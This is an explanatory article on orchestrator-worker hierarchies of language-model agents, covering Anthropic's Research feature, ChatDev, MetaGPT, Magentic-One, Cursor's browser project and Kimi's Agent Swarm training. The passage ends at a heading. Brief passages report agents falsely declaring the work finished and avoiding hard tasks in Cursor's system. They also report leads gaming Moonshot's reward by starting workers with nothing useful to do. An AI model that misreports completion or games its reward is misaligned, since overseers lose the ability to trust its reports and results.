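# Orchestrator-worker hierarchies among language-model agents in practice

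## Lead agents, workers and why work is split between them

In an orchestrator-worker hierarchy, one AI agent plans a task, assigns parts of it to other agents and combines their results. Companies use these hierarchies for jobs too large for a single agent, such as answering a question that requires information from hundreds of web pages.

The agents run on language models, which are programs that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and then train to follow instructions. A model reads and writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and customers usually pay by the token. It can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Once a user's request or a search result falls outside that window, it has no effect on what the model writes next.

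On its own, a large language model (LLM) only writes text. To act, it needs ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness. The model writes a request, such as to run a search or edit a file. The harness carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model reads the result and chooses its next step. A model working in this loop is an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

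In a hierarchy, the lead is the agent that plans and assigns the work, and a worker is an agent that carries out one part of it. The lead gives each worker written instructions, called the brief, and the worker sends back a report when it stops. Developers use different terms, and many call the lead an orchestrator and the workers subagents.

### One request through Anthropic's Research feature

Research is a mode of the Claude app that searches the web and a user's connected email, calendar and documents, then writes an answer with citations. Anthropic launched it in April 2025 with the post *Claude takes research to new places*. Two months later, the company's engineers published an account of how it works, detailed enough to follow a request from start to finish.

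One of their test questions was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. This is more tedious than difficult, because there are dozens of companies and looking up one board does not help with the next.

Before acting, the lead writes out its reasoning as text to work out which tools suit the question, how hard the question is, how many workers to start and what each of them should do. It then saves this plan to a memory outside its context window, because in the 2025 design the window held 200,000 tokens, roughly 150,000 words, and the system cut off anything beyond that. A lead that lost its plan halfway through could easily lose track of which companies it had already assigned to workers.

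Next the lead starts its workers, typically three to five at a time. For the board question, the obvious split is by company, with a batch of names for each worker. Each worker's brief should specify what to find, what form to return it in, which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends. Early versions of the feature often sent briefs that were too vague to do this.

Each worker has its own context window. It searches, reads the results and bases its next search on what is still missing, often running three or more tools at once. Workers differ from older systems, which fetched the passages most similar to a question and answered from those, mainly in adapting their searches to what they find. A worker that finds an outdated list of directors, for example, can search for a newer one. It may read a great many pages about its batch of companies and send the lead a report as short as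 a list of names.

In the system as Anthropic described it, the lead waited until every worker in the set had finished. It could not redirect a worker under way, the workers could not communicate with one another, and one slow search could hold up the whole run. Once the reports are in, the lead reads them together and decides whether they are enough. If some boards are still missing, it can start more workers or change its approach, and it repeats the cycle until it judges the material sufficient.

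The findings then go to a separate citation agent. It reads the draft and its source documents, finds the passages that support each claim and adds the citations, without doing any new research. The user then receives the result.

On the board question, the hierarchy found the correct answers and a single agent, running its searches one at a time, did not. This is one example, chosen by the company that sells the product, and the question suits splitting the work about as well as any could.

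Anthropic has made few public changes to Research since then. The July 2025 version of its help page, *Using Research on Claude*, still called the feature a beta. The June 2026 version, *Use research on Claude*, doesn't have that label and lists the feature for all paid plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) contain no entry about Research between August 2025 and mid-November 2026.

The models and the app around the feature changed in that time. In November 2025 the app began to summarise earlier messages when a conversation neared its length limit. In January 2026 Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4, the lead in its 2025 tests, from the app's model menu, and in February it released a model with a million-token context window, in beta. So Research almost certainly runs on newer models now, and the 200,000-token cut-off may well be gone. The basic design seems to have lasted longer. Anthropic's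 *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, still described Research as a lead that sends workers to research different sides of a question in parallel.

### Why not use one agent?

A single agent has the same search tools and could in principle do everything in the run above by working through the companies one by one. The main reason to split the work is the context window.

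Splitting work among agents lets them read more than one context window can hold. Five workers with 200,000 tokens each can read up to a million tokens between them, while the lead reads only their five short reports. Models also tend to do worse as their windows fill with material irrelevant to the current step. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, which stay in the window through the whole diagnosis. If a worker does the lookup, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Long programming sessions have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that every file the agent has opened and every tangent it has abandoned stays in the window, which slows responses and raises the cost.

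The drawback of this saving is that the lead never sees what the worker left out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) centres its comparison of agent designs on this problem. A single agent keeps its whole history in one place and can consult any of it, as long as it fits. Several agents have to compress what they know into messages, and much of what goes wrong in hierarchies starts with the information lost in doing so.

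Splitting also lets workers run at the same time. How much time this saves depends on the comparison. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that parallel workers and parallel searches had cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with earlier agents that ran their searches one at a time. In January 2026 it warned that systems of several agents often take longer than a single agent, which does much less work in total. The main gain from running in parallel, in Anthropic's words, is "thoroughness, not speed", since it keeps the wait for a broader search tolerable.

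Finally, workers can have different tools, permissions and models from the lead and from each other. An agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that works across a customer database, a marketing system and a messaging service, each with ten to fifteen operations, and confuses similar operations on different platforms. Giving each platform to a separate worker makes this confusion less likely, provided the lead sends each request to the right worker. A worker that only gathers information can have read-only access to the files. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the workers on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller and cheaper model.

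This last reason looks like the weakest, since a single agent can now search for the tools it needs and load their descriptions on demand. Better handling of long contexts is also weakening the first reason. Anthropic expects the point at which splitting work becomes worthwhile to keep moving as models improve.

### What is and is not a hierarchy

Plenty of systems contain several agents without being hierarchies. The cleanest way to tell them apart is to ask who may send messages to whom, and Kim and colleagues define their designs in this way. Write $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the workers, $a_{\text{orch}}$ for the lead and $C$ for the set of permitted channels. A hierarchy, which they call a centralized system, has

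$$C = \{(a_{\text{orch}}, a_i) : \forall i\},$$

so every message has the lead at one end. In a flat team, several agents of equal standing with no lead, anyone can write to anyone:

$$C = \{(a_i, a_j) : \forall i, j,\ i \neq j\}.$$

A lead with five workers manages five communication channels, while a flat team of five agents has ten. The lead also divides the task and monitors progress, and in some designs it can also overrule a worker or decide when to stop. A flat team has to settle these matters through several rounds of discussion.

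A pattern's name can be misleading about whether it is a hierarchy. In Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the "agent teams" pattern is a hierarchy in the sense used here, because a coordinator hands out the work. Unlike the workers in Research, its workers persist from one assignment to the next and build up knowledge of their part of the job. The post's "shared state" pattern does resemble a flat team, since agents read from and write to a common store and no agent is in charge. Some systems mix the two, with a lead that hands out tasks and workers that may also message each other.

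An agent that uses many tools or reviews its own work is still a single agent, because it makes all its decisions in one loop.

A fixed pipeline, in which one model might draft, a second check and a third polish, differs from a hierarchy because a developer sets the order of the steps beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), such sequential workflows are among the three designs that cover most production systems. The lead in Research, by contrast, decides how many workers to start, and decides again after reading their reports. The distinction is not always clear in practice. The citation step in Research always comes last, so that part of the system is a pipeline. Anthropic's stock example of a lead with workers is an automated code review that always runs the same four checks, on security, test coverage, style and architecture. Ordinary software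 could send out those checks just as well, so the lead has little to decide until it writes the combined review.

In voting, several agents answer the same question separately and the most common answer wins, so the work is not divided among them. If one of nine voters crashes, the other eight still produce an answer, whereas if the worker responsible for a batch of companies crashes, those companies' boards are missing from the list. Kim and colleagues tested a similar system without the vote, which they call an independent system. A final step joined the agents' outputs together, so any gain had to come from running the agents in parallel.

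A worker that only answers one search question is the hardest case to classify. Schmid (2026) calls this an inline tool in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, a guide for developers. The main agent sends a task and gets back a result, which looks the same to it as opening a file, so it is unclear whether this arrangement is a hierarchy.

It makes sense to call a tool a worker when it chooses its own actions in a loop. A command to open a file returns the file or an error, but a worker can misread the question and return a plausible answer to a different one. When the worker runs as an inline tool, the main agent can't step in before the result arrives. Larger systems have the same basic weakness. If the call only triggers one pass through a model, with no choice of what to do next, "tool" is the better word. Anthropic's sample code for the order lookup is a borderline case because it makes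 a single call to a model that has a single tool available.

### Where such systems are in use

By late 2026, lead-and-worker designs are common in commercial products. Anthropic's research assistant, Research, uses one, and Snowflake (2026), a data-storage firm, describes a similar Deep Research mode that splits a question into parts, investigates them in parallel across a customer's data and writes a sourced report. Snowflake calls these parts "sub-investigations" and does not specify that each is a separate agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a main agent that writes the code itself and sends workers to search large codebases. Claude Cowork uses the same design for office work and, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, may run several workers at once on complex tasks. For large code migrations, Anthropic describes a coordinator that assigns each service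 in a codebase to its own long-lived worker and tests the whole system at the end. Anthropic gives this as an example of where the design fits and does not report a migration carried out that way.

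## How a lead divides the work

The list of companies already divided the question about board members into parts. Most tasks come without such a list, so someone has to decide what the parts are, who does them and in what order. Developers can decide this before any task arrives by giving every agent a fixed job, or they can leave it to the lead, which plans at the start and changes the plan as reports come in. If a task is too large for one lead to keep track of, that lead can create further leads under it. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that it had trained specifically to delegate, whereas earlier leads had relied on written instructions.

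### Roles fixed in advance

Two systems from 2023 copied the organisation of a software company. One of them, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), gave agents job titles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. A user typed a short request, such as one for the board game Gomoku, and the system returned a small program. Every request went through the same three phases of design, coding and testing, which the developers had divided into five subtasks: designing the program, writing the code, completing it, reviewing it and running it.

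Two agents handled each subtask by talking to each other. One gave instructions and the other proposed solutions. In the review, for example, the reviewer pointed out a bug and the programmer fixed it. The programmer could first ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library. The conversation stopped after two attempted changes in a row left the code as it was, or after ten rounds. Only the agreed solution went on to the next phase, because the context windows of the time could not hold the whole conversation.

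In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), the agents are still organized as a company, but they exchange documents instead of holding conversations. *MetaGPT* compares agents that chat to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little with each retelling. A product manager turns the request into a list of requirements. An architect turns the requirements into a design, which names the program's files, its data structures and the interfaces through which its parts call each other. A project manager divides the design into coding tasks, engineers write the code, and a final agent writes tests. The agents put all their documents in a shared pool, and each agent starts only when the documents it depends on are there.

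In both systems, the developers divided the work once for all requests, so a small game and a data-visualisation tool go through the same phases. MetaGPT's project manager comes closest to a lead, but it assigns only the coding. No agent can add or skip a phase, so both systems are closer to fixed pipelines than to hierarchies.

MetaGPT and ChatDev each beat the other in tests by their own developers, so the results are not much use for ranking them. Hong and colleagues rated programs from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) on seven tasks from a set they had written, and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 against 2.25 for ChatDev. Qian and colleagues used 1,200 requests of their own and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs compiled and ran, against 41% for MetaGPT and 36% for a single agent. But a program could run without being finished, and 44% of ChatDev's programs contained placeholders where code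 should have been. ChatDev used about three times as many tokens as the single agent and took nearly ten times as long.

Both teams also tested what the roles contributed. MetaGPT's programs scored 1.0 on the same four-point scale with only an engineer. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4.0 and the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. Those averages cover just two tasks. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions but kept the phases, the share of ChatDev's programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%.

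Some effects of the roles had little to do with dividing the work. A ChatDev programmer agent built a graphical interface when its role description mentioned a preference for them, and wrote a text-only program without that line. A single agent given the same line could have done the same.

Qian and colleagues themselves considered ChatDev better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world software, because its agents tended to write very simple logic when a request was vague. Later work loosened the fixed process. *Think-on-Process* (2024), for example, generates a new process for each request, which ChatDev then follows. By 2026, developers were advertising the absence of fixed roles. Kimi's launch post for the K2.5 model promises that the lead creates its workers without a predefined workflow. Researchers now study ChatDev and MetaGPT mostly to learn how often such systems fail and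 why. Fixed roles still make sense where the steps are the same every time, as in Anthropic's example of automated code review.

### A lead that replans as it goes

In Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a lead directs four workers: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The last contains no language model, so strictly speaking it is a tool. The developers fixed what each worker can do, but the lead decides during the task which of them to use, in what order and for what.

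The lead keeps two written records, which Microsoft calls ledgers. Suppose a user asks for a short slide presentation on the AI safety papers of the past month. The lead first fills in the task ledger, which has four groups: facts the user gave or the lead has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. The guesses are mostly things the model remembers from its training but has not checked. Keeping them separate lets the agents use them when stuck, with less risk of treating a false memory as a finding.

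The lead then reads the descriptions of its workers and adds a plan in ordinary sentences. For the slides, the browser agent might search for the papers and download them, the file agent might extract the main points, and the coding agent might write a program that builds the presentation. Neither the lead nor the workers have to follow this plan exactly. What happens next depends on the progress ledger, which the lead fills in before every step by answering five questions:

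- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What instruction should that worker get?

If the lead finds repetition or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. While the counter is at two or less, the lead gives the next instruction, which leaves room for small mishaps such as a page that fails to load. Once the counter passes two, the lead goes back to the task ledger. It writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, corrects the facts and guesses, and makes a new plan. All the agents then clear their context windows, so workers can't carry on with the old plan, but they also lose anything that isn't in the ledger. The cycle repeats until the lead considers the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. It then gives its answer or, failing that, its best guess.

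The lead can change the division of work in the middle of a task, which no agent in ChatDev or MetaGPT could do. This doesn't make the work faster, because the lead calls its workers one at a time, as *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) points out. The counter also depends on the lead's judgement, so if a worker returns wrong but plausible results, the lead will see progress and the counter will stay where it is. In Microsoft's tests, the system completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, which put it roughly level with the best systems of late 2024.

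Later systems kept the ledgers but no longer left them to the lead alone. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the lead still fills in a progress ledger at every step, but the user must approve any new plan. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has a stricter task ledger. It records each task's number, description, owner and status, and ordinary software checks that every open task has an owner. Vague wording is less likely to hide an unfinished task there than in Magentic-One's progress ledger, which contains the lead's opinion of how the work is going.

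### Planners that create planners

Magentic-One's lead has to keep track of the whole task, which becomes very hard when the work runs for a week and produces a million lines of code. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran into this problem when it used agents to write a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, described the problem in January 2026 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and in more detail a month later in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

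Lin started with one agent, asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, declared success far too early and got stuck on complicated details. Lin then had an agent draw up a dependency graph, a chart of which tasks must be finished before others can start, and manually started agents on tasks that could run in parallel. These agents produced more, but the results were not much better because they couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

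The next design was a flat team whose agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and update their status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, while the others waited. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it, and twenty agents completed about as much work as one to three would have.

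Lin replaced the lock with a rule that an agent's change fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, since none of them was responsible for the browser as a whole. This avoidance is a stronger argument for having a lead than the waiting, which better software might have fixed.

Lin's next design therefore gave the responsibility to one agent, the executor. A planner set out the approach and the expected results, and the executor acted as the lead, responsible for completing the plan and able to start workers for parts of it. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the system should run another round. Workers could now concentrate on one task each, and many of the coordination problems went away. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and with more workers,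 it was more likely that one would be very slow. The plan also stayed fixed until the next round, so agents that had started in the wrong direction kept going. Lin found the design too rigid and dropped it.

To loosen the design, Lin merged the planner into the executor. This continuous executor worked without rounds, so it could start new tasks at any time and change its plan whenever it got new information. Lin also removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor then began to pause at random, do work that it should have delegated, refuse to create more than a few narrow tasks, fail to merge the workers' changes properly and declare the project finished too early.

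Lin attributes the trouble to the executor having too many jobs: planning, exploring the code, doing research, starting tasks, checking on workers, reviewing code, editing it, merging the results and judging whether the work was complete. This is plausible, but Lin does not report removing the jobs one at a time to see which caused the trouble. Without the judge, the system also had no separate agent to contradict an early claim of success.

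In the final design, planners only plan and write no code. A root planner is responsible for everything in the user's instructions. When part of its job is large enough to divide further, it creates another planner for that part, and that planner can do the same. Workers pick up the tasks that planners have written. Each worker has information about its own task but not about the rest of the system. It works on its own copy of the code and writes one report at the end, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task. A report can prompt that planner to create more tasks even after it had considered its part finished.

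Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, interviewed Lin and watched one of these trees work on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Planners below the root handled areas such as matching style rules to parts of a page, reading stylesheets, and custom properties. The tree had nine planners and 111 tasks under way at the time. How finely a planner divides its part depends a good deal on its instructions. When Lin asked planners for "many tasks", they created only a few, but when he asked for 20 to 100, they created many more.

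Lin had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the work of all the others. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it and left merging to the workers. The lock on the shared file, the rounds and the integrator all made many agents wait for one thing. A tree of planners has fewer of these bottlenecks, because each report goes to one planner and each planner deals only with its own part of the work.

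The system ran for a week without intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, per hour. Lin told Willison that some 2,000 agents were running at the peak, about 300 to a machine. People at Cursor still made the first division of the work, splitting the browser into several streams, each with its own instructions and machine.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the design. Lin did not report running the designs side by side, and Cursor changed models during the project, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, which Lin found much better at long autonomous work. The finished browser could load Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and with JavaScript switched off. Soon afterwards, Willison (2026) reported that one engineer with one agent had built a solid basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws the page, in three days and 20,000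 lines of code. A basic renderer evidently did not need thousands of agents, though Cursor's project attempted more, including its own JavaScript engine.

### A lead trained to delegate

According to Lin, the models in Cursor's system were not explicitly trained to work this way. Moonshot AI explicitly trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do so. In a mode called Agent Swarm, the model can start up to 100 workers, which together take up to 1,500 steps. The user supplies only the task. The lead decides how many workers to create, what each should specialise in and when to start them, then combines their results into one answer.

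Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high scores. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that only the lead learned this way, while the workers were unchanged copies of earlier versions of the model. If the workers had also been learning, it would have been hard to tell which agents to reward, because a team can reach the right answer even if one worker makes mistakes, or fail even if most do well. Because the workers stayed fixed, the lead could treat their reports much as it treats search results, and the training improved only its decisions about what to delegate. To save computation, Moonshot began with small models as workers and switched to larger ones later.

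The reward for a solution $y$ to a task $x$ has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1 \cdot r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 \cdot r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning, Moonshot's name for the method. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how good the solution is. It is not enough by itself, because leads trained for parallel work often settle into doing every step themselves, in sequence, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. A lead that has not yet learned to delegate will do it badly, so at first it may well score higher by working alone, and then it never gets the practice it needs. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ counters this by rewarding the lead for starting workers.

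A lead can also collect this reward by starting many workers with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ therefore rewards the share of subtasks that workers complete. A lead could presumably collect that reward too, by handing out trivial subtasks. But $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights of the two extra terms, shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the solution earns a reward.

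Moonshot also limited how long the lead could take, and the way it measured length matters. If it had counted every step by every agent, there would have been little reason to run workers side by side. It counted critical steps instead, which follow the longest chain of work:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( m_t + \max_i w_{t,i} \right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of critical steps in a run of $T$ stages. In stage $t$ the lead takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and worker $i$ takes $w_{t,i}$. Each stage counts only the lead's steps and those of the slowest worker, so dividing the work evenly matters more than using many workers. Suppose the lead spends one step starting ten workers, and nine need 20 steps while one needs 60. The agents take 241 steps in total, but the stage counts as 61. Adding workers will not lower the stage's count unless they take over some of the 60-step job. If the lead spreads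 the same work evenly among the ten, each needs 24 steps and the stage counts as 25.

The training tasks also favored parallel work, though none of them told the lead to work that way. They required searching many independent sources or reading long collections of documents, which a single agent would have struggled to finish within its step limit. As training went on, the lead became more accurate and ran more workers at once.

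*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains another lead in a similar way. Its reward is the sum of four parts, for a correct answer, the right output format, varied tool use and efficiency. The tool-use part includes a bonus for making several calls in the same round, so here too the developers reward the lead directly for parallel work and not only for the final answer.

Most of Agent Swarm's gain on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, was available without any workers. Moonshot's K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with Agent Swarm, but the single agent often ran out of context window. A single agent that discarded old material when the window filled up scored 74.9%, although Moonshot reports that the swarm needed substantially fewer critical steps than this version. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many items from many sources, the swarm raised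 the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score in at most a third of the time, and sometimes in less than a quarter.

No one outside Moonshot can easily check how much of this comes from the training. *Kimi K2.5* does not compare the trained lead with the same model before it learned to delegate, and a review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), notes that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm. *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test of models as leads, measures how many workers a lead keeps running at once and how much time this saves over doing the same steps one after another. K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. Even a trained lead can start workers that mostly wait or repeat each other's work.

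Moonshot has since raised the limits. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps for the next model, K2.6, and attributes these limits to the same training method. The review treats the figures as a description of what the product allows, not as evidence of better training.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, outscored the K2.5 swarm on BrowseComp as a single agent. Moonshot reports a score of 90.4%, with a context window of a million tokens and no measures to save space in it. The announcement lists no separate score for a K3 swarm. The larger window does not explain the whole difference, because K3 is also a much stronger model in other ways. K3 still uses workers for some jobs. In one of Moonshot's examples, it ran more than 20 at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events.

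### When one part depends on another

Work divides well only if each part depends little on choices made in the others, whoever divides it. In one of Kimi's examples, a user wants the top three video creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and the lead creates one worker for each niche. What one worker finds doesn't change what another should look for. In another example, from Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, 20 workers each rewrite *The Three-Body Problem* in the style of a different author. If they were each writing one chapter of a new novel instead, they would need to agree on the plot first.

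In the simpler kind of dependence, one part needs another's result before it can start. A lead can record these dependencies in a graph and leave the timing to the harness. The method in *ParaAgent* (2026) runs all the subtasks that don't depend on any others at the same time and stores their results. It then removes them from the graph, which frees the subtasks that were waiting only for them, and repeats until the graph is empty. For example, one worker can look up a company's address while another looks up its chief executive, but a search for the chief executive's earlier jobs has to wait for the name.

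Moonshot's measure shows how much such waiting slows the work. Ten independent parts of 24 steps each take 25 critical steps, including one for the lead to start the workers. If each part needs the result of the one before, the lead has to start ten workers in turn, and the count rises to 250. A single agent could do the same work in 240 steps and would not have to pass anything on in a report.

Choices that several parts share are harder to handle, because they often do not appear in any graph. One programmer can write the code that saves data while another writes the code that reads it. Neither has to wait for the other, but the two parts will not work together unless both programmers assume the same file format. MetaGPT's architect addressed this by defining the interfaces before any engineer started.

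A lead can also try to keep its workers' tasks separate. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a lead directs three to five workers that translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. It gives each worker its own set of files, because two agents that edit the same file produce conflicting changes that are hard to reconcile. The developers had not told it to do this. It also learned to order tasks when necessary, and had one worker scout a proof before another wrote it.

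Lin told Willison that most commits to Cursor's browser did not conflict, because the planners mostly gave workers parts that did not overlap. But some parts depended on others that did not exist yet. One agent needed a JavaScript engine while other agents were still writing it, so it added an existing one, QuickJS, as a stopgap. This let the agent continue its task but left the project with two engines.

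People and leads can change how much the parts depend on each other, to some extent, by arranging the work differently. In a later run, the agents reorganised Cursor's browser from one large block of code into many self-contained packages. Workers then spent far less time waiting for the code to compile, and the system got through several times as much work. But every part depends on the arrangement, so someone has to choose a good one before the workers build on it. The first version of Cursor's browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the instructions people had written at the start.

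## What the lead tells each worker

Once a lead has divided a task, it has to explain each part to a worker that usually hasn't seen any of the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, a lead that starts a fresh worker in Claude Code can pass it only one piece of text, the brief. If the worker needs a file path, an error message or a decision the user made earlier, the lead has to include it in the brief.

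The harness adds a little to what the lead tells the worker: a standing description of the worker's role, basic details such as the working directory and, for most workers, the notes that a project's developers keep for every agent to read. But Anthropic starts the two built-in workers for exploring and planning without those notes, to keep them fast and cheap. So a user who records in the notes which of two folders holds the current code can't assume that every worker knows it.

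### What belongs in a brief

Anthropic's requirements for a brief in Research, from the objective to the boundaries of the task, grew out of early failures. The engineers at first let the lead write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one run, Anthropic reports, one worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. All three had followed the brief, which gave no year or industry, and none could see what the others were reading.

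A worker needs guidance on which sources to use because it may otherwise search in the wrong place. For example, it won't find an answer on the web if the answer exists only in a company's Slack messages. Anthropic's early agents tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic PDFs and personal blogs, until the engineers added advice on source quality to the prompts.

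Leads were also poor judges of how much work a question needed, and some early ones started 50 workers for a simple query. Anthropic therefore put rules of thumb into the lead's instructions. Finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten workers. A lead can include such a budget in the brief. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that the brief also state the criteria for success and when to stop and report uncertainty. Without a stopping point, a worker may keep looking for something that doesn't exist, as some of Anthropic's early agents did.

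### Cognition's argument for sharing everything

The day before Anthropic published this advice, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against splitting work among agents at all. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) starts from the uncontroversial premise that even a very capable agent can't do a job well without knowing the job's context. The next premise is that a brief loses some of that context, since most real tasks have many details that a reader can misunderstand.

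In Yan's example, a user wants a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The lead asks one worker for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The lead then has to combine the two mismatched parts.

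In this toy case, copying the user's request into both briefs would probably help. Yan replies that a real request takes shape over a long conversation, and that the lead has often read files or run searches before dividing the work. Any of those details might change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share full traces, the complete records of their messages, actions and results, and not only single messages.

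Even with full traces, the bird and the background may still come out in different visual styles, because the two workers run at the same time and neither can see what the other is doing. The second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. A worker that draws a bird has chosen a style, even if no one asked it to. Yan advised developers to rule out by default any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that satisfies both is a single agent that does everything in order.

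Yan reports no measurements and admits that the game may seem contrived, but coding tools had already run into the first problem. In 2024 many of them, including Devin, had a large model describe a change to the code and a small model make it. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025 a single model more often did both.

The second principle matters much less for workers that only look things up, because finding a list of directors doesn't restrict what other workers can do. Yan accepted this use and approved of how Claude Code's workers at the time answered questions but wrote no code. When parts do have to fit together, a lead can settle a choice beforehand and put it in both briefs, as MetaGPT's architect did with the interfaces. This works only for choices the lead foresees, and Yan's worry is about the others.

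### What it costs to copy everything

Sharing full traces conflicts with the main reason for having workers. Suppose a lead has used 100,000 tokens by the time it starts five workers, each with a window of 200,000. If each worker gets a full copy, together they take in 500,000 tokens before starting work, and each has half its window left. Yan concedes that context windows limit the principle and suggests, for very long tasks, a separate model that compresses the history into its key details and decisions. But that model has to choose what matters from a long history, as a lead does when it writes a brief, and it can leave out the same things.

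*RobotUse* (2026) tested the kind of design Yan prefers, on robot tasks. A single agent working in one continuous conversation used 4.9 times as many tokens as a lead with separate workers and cost 2.4 times as much. It succeeded in 40.8% of 120 attempts, against 45.0% for the lead and workers, a difference of only five attempts. The saving depends on task length. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) replayed recorded runs as if each subtask had kept only the context it depended on, and estimated that this would save 8% of input tokens in the shortest tasks and 33% in the longest.

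A full copy of the lead's context may also make the worker's answers worse. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested workers on 50 GAIA questions with three amounts of background: the instruction alone, the lead's full context, or a selection made by the lead. They report average scores of 86%, 84% and 96%, but their scores for each difficulty level work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, which doesn't match those averages. The selection scores highest either way, though a margin of four questions could easily be chance.

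A full trace can mislead a worker because it includes conclusions the lead has since dropped. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models counting and addition tasks with enough evidence to solve them. The models averaged 72% with the evidence alone and 95% when they also received the lead's correct conclusion. Adding 32 copies of an earlier, wrong conclusion lowered the average to 74%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Those with 4 and 8 billion lost two or three points, and commercial models are generally far larger.

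Larger models did no better when the trace contained only the wrong conclusion. All four models followed it in at least 69% of cases, and the two larger ones in at least 90%. So a lead that copies its trace to a worker before noticing its own mistake is likely to pass the mistake on.

Giving a worker too little background also causes problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), workers tried to write computer-checked proofs. After a failed attempt, the lead could either resume the same worker or start a new one that received only the lead's advice. New workers ran more than five times as many searches for each proof they submitted, because they had to rediscover what the earlier worker already knew.

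Several systems therefore use something between a short brief and a full copy of the lead's context. Under the rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation in office work, every brief must make sense on its own, but the lead should resume an existing worker if it already has the relevant context. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, the lead can attach note files to a brief, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, or a memo from the worker that scouted the proof. The new worker learns what the scout found without reading everything the scout read. Claude Code offers both a fresh worker and a full copy, which it calls a fork.

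By April 2026, Cognition no longer shared full traces in every case. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) still recommends copying the whole context when one model asks a stronger one for advice, since a selection might leave out something the stronger model needs. But Cognition's reviewers work best when they share no context with the agent that wrote the code.

### Briefs that prescribe or assume too much

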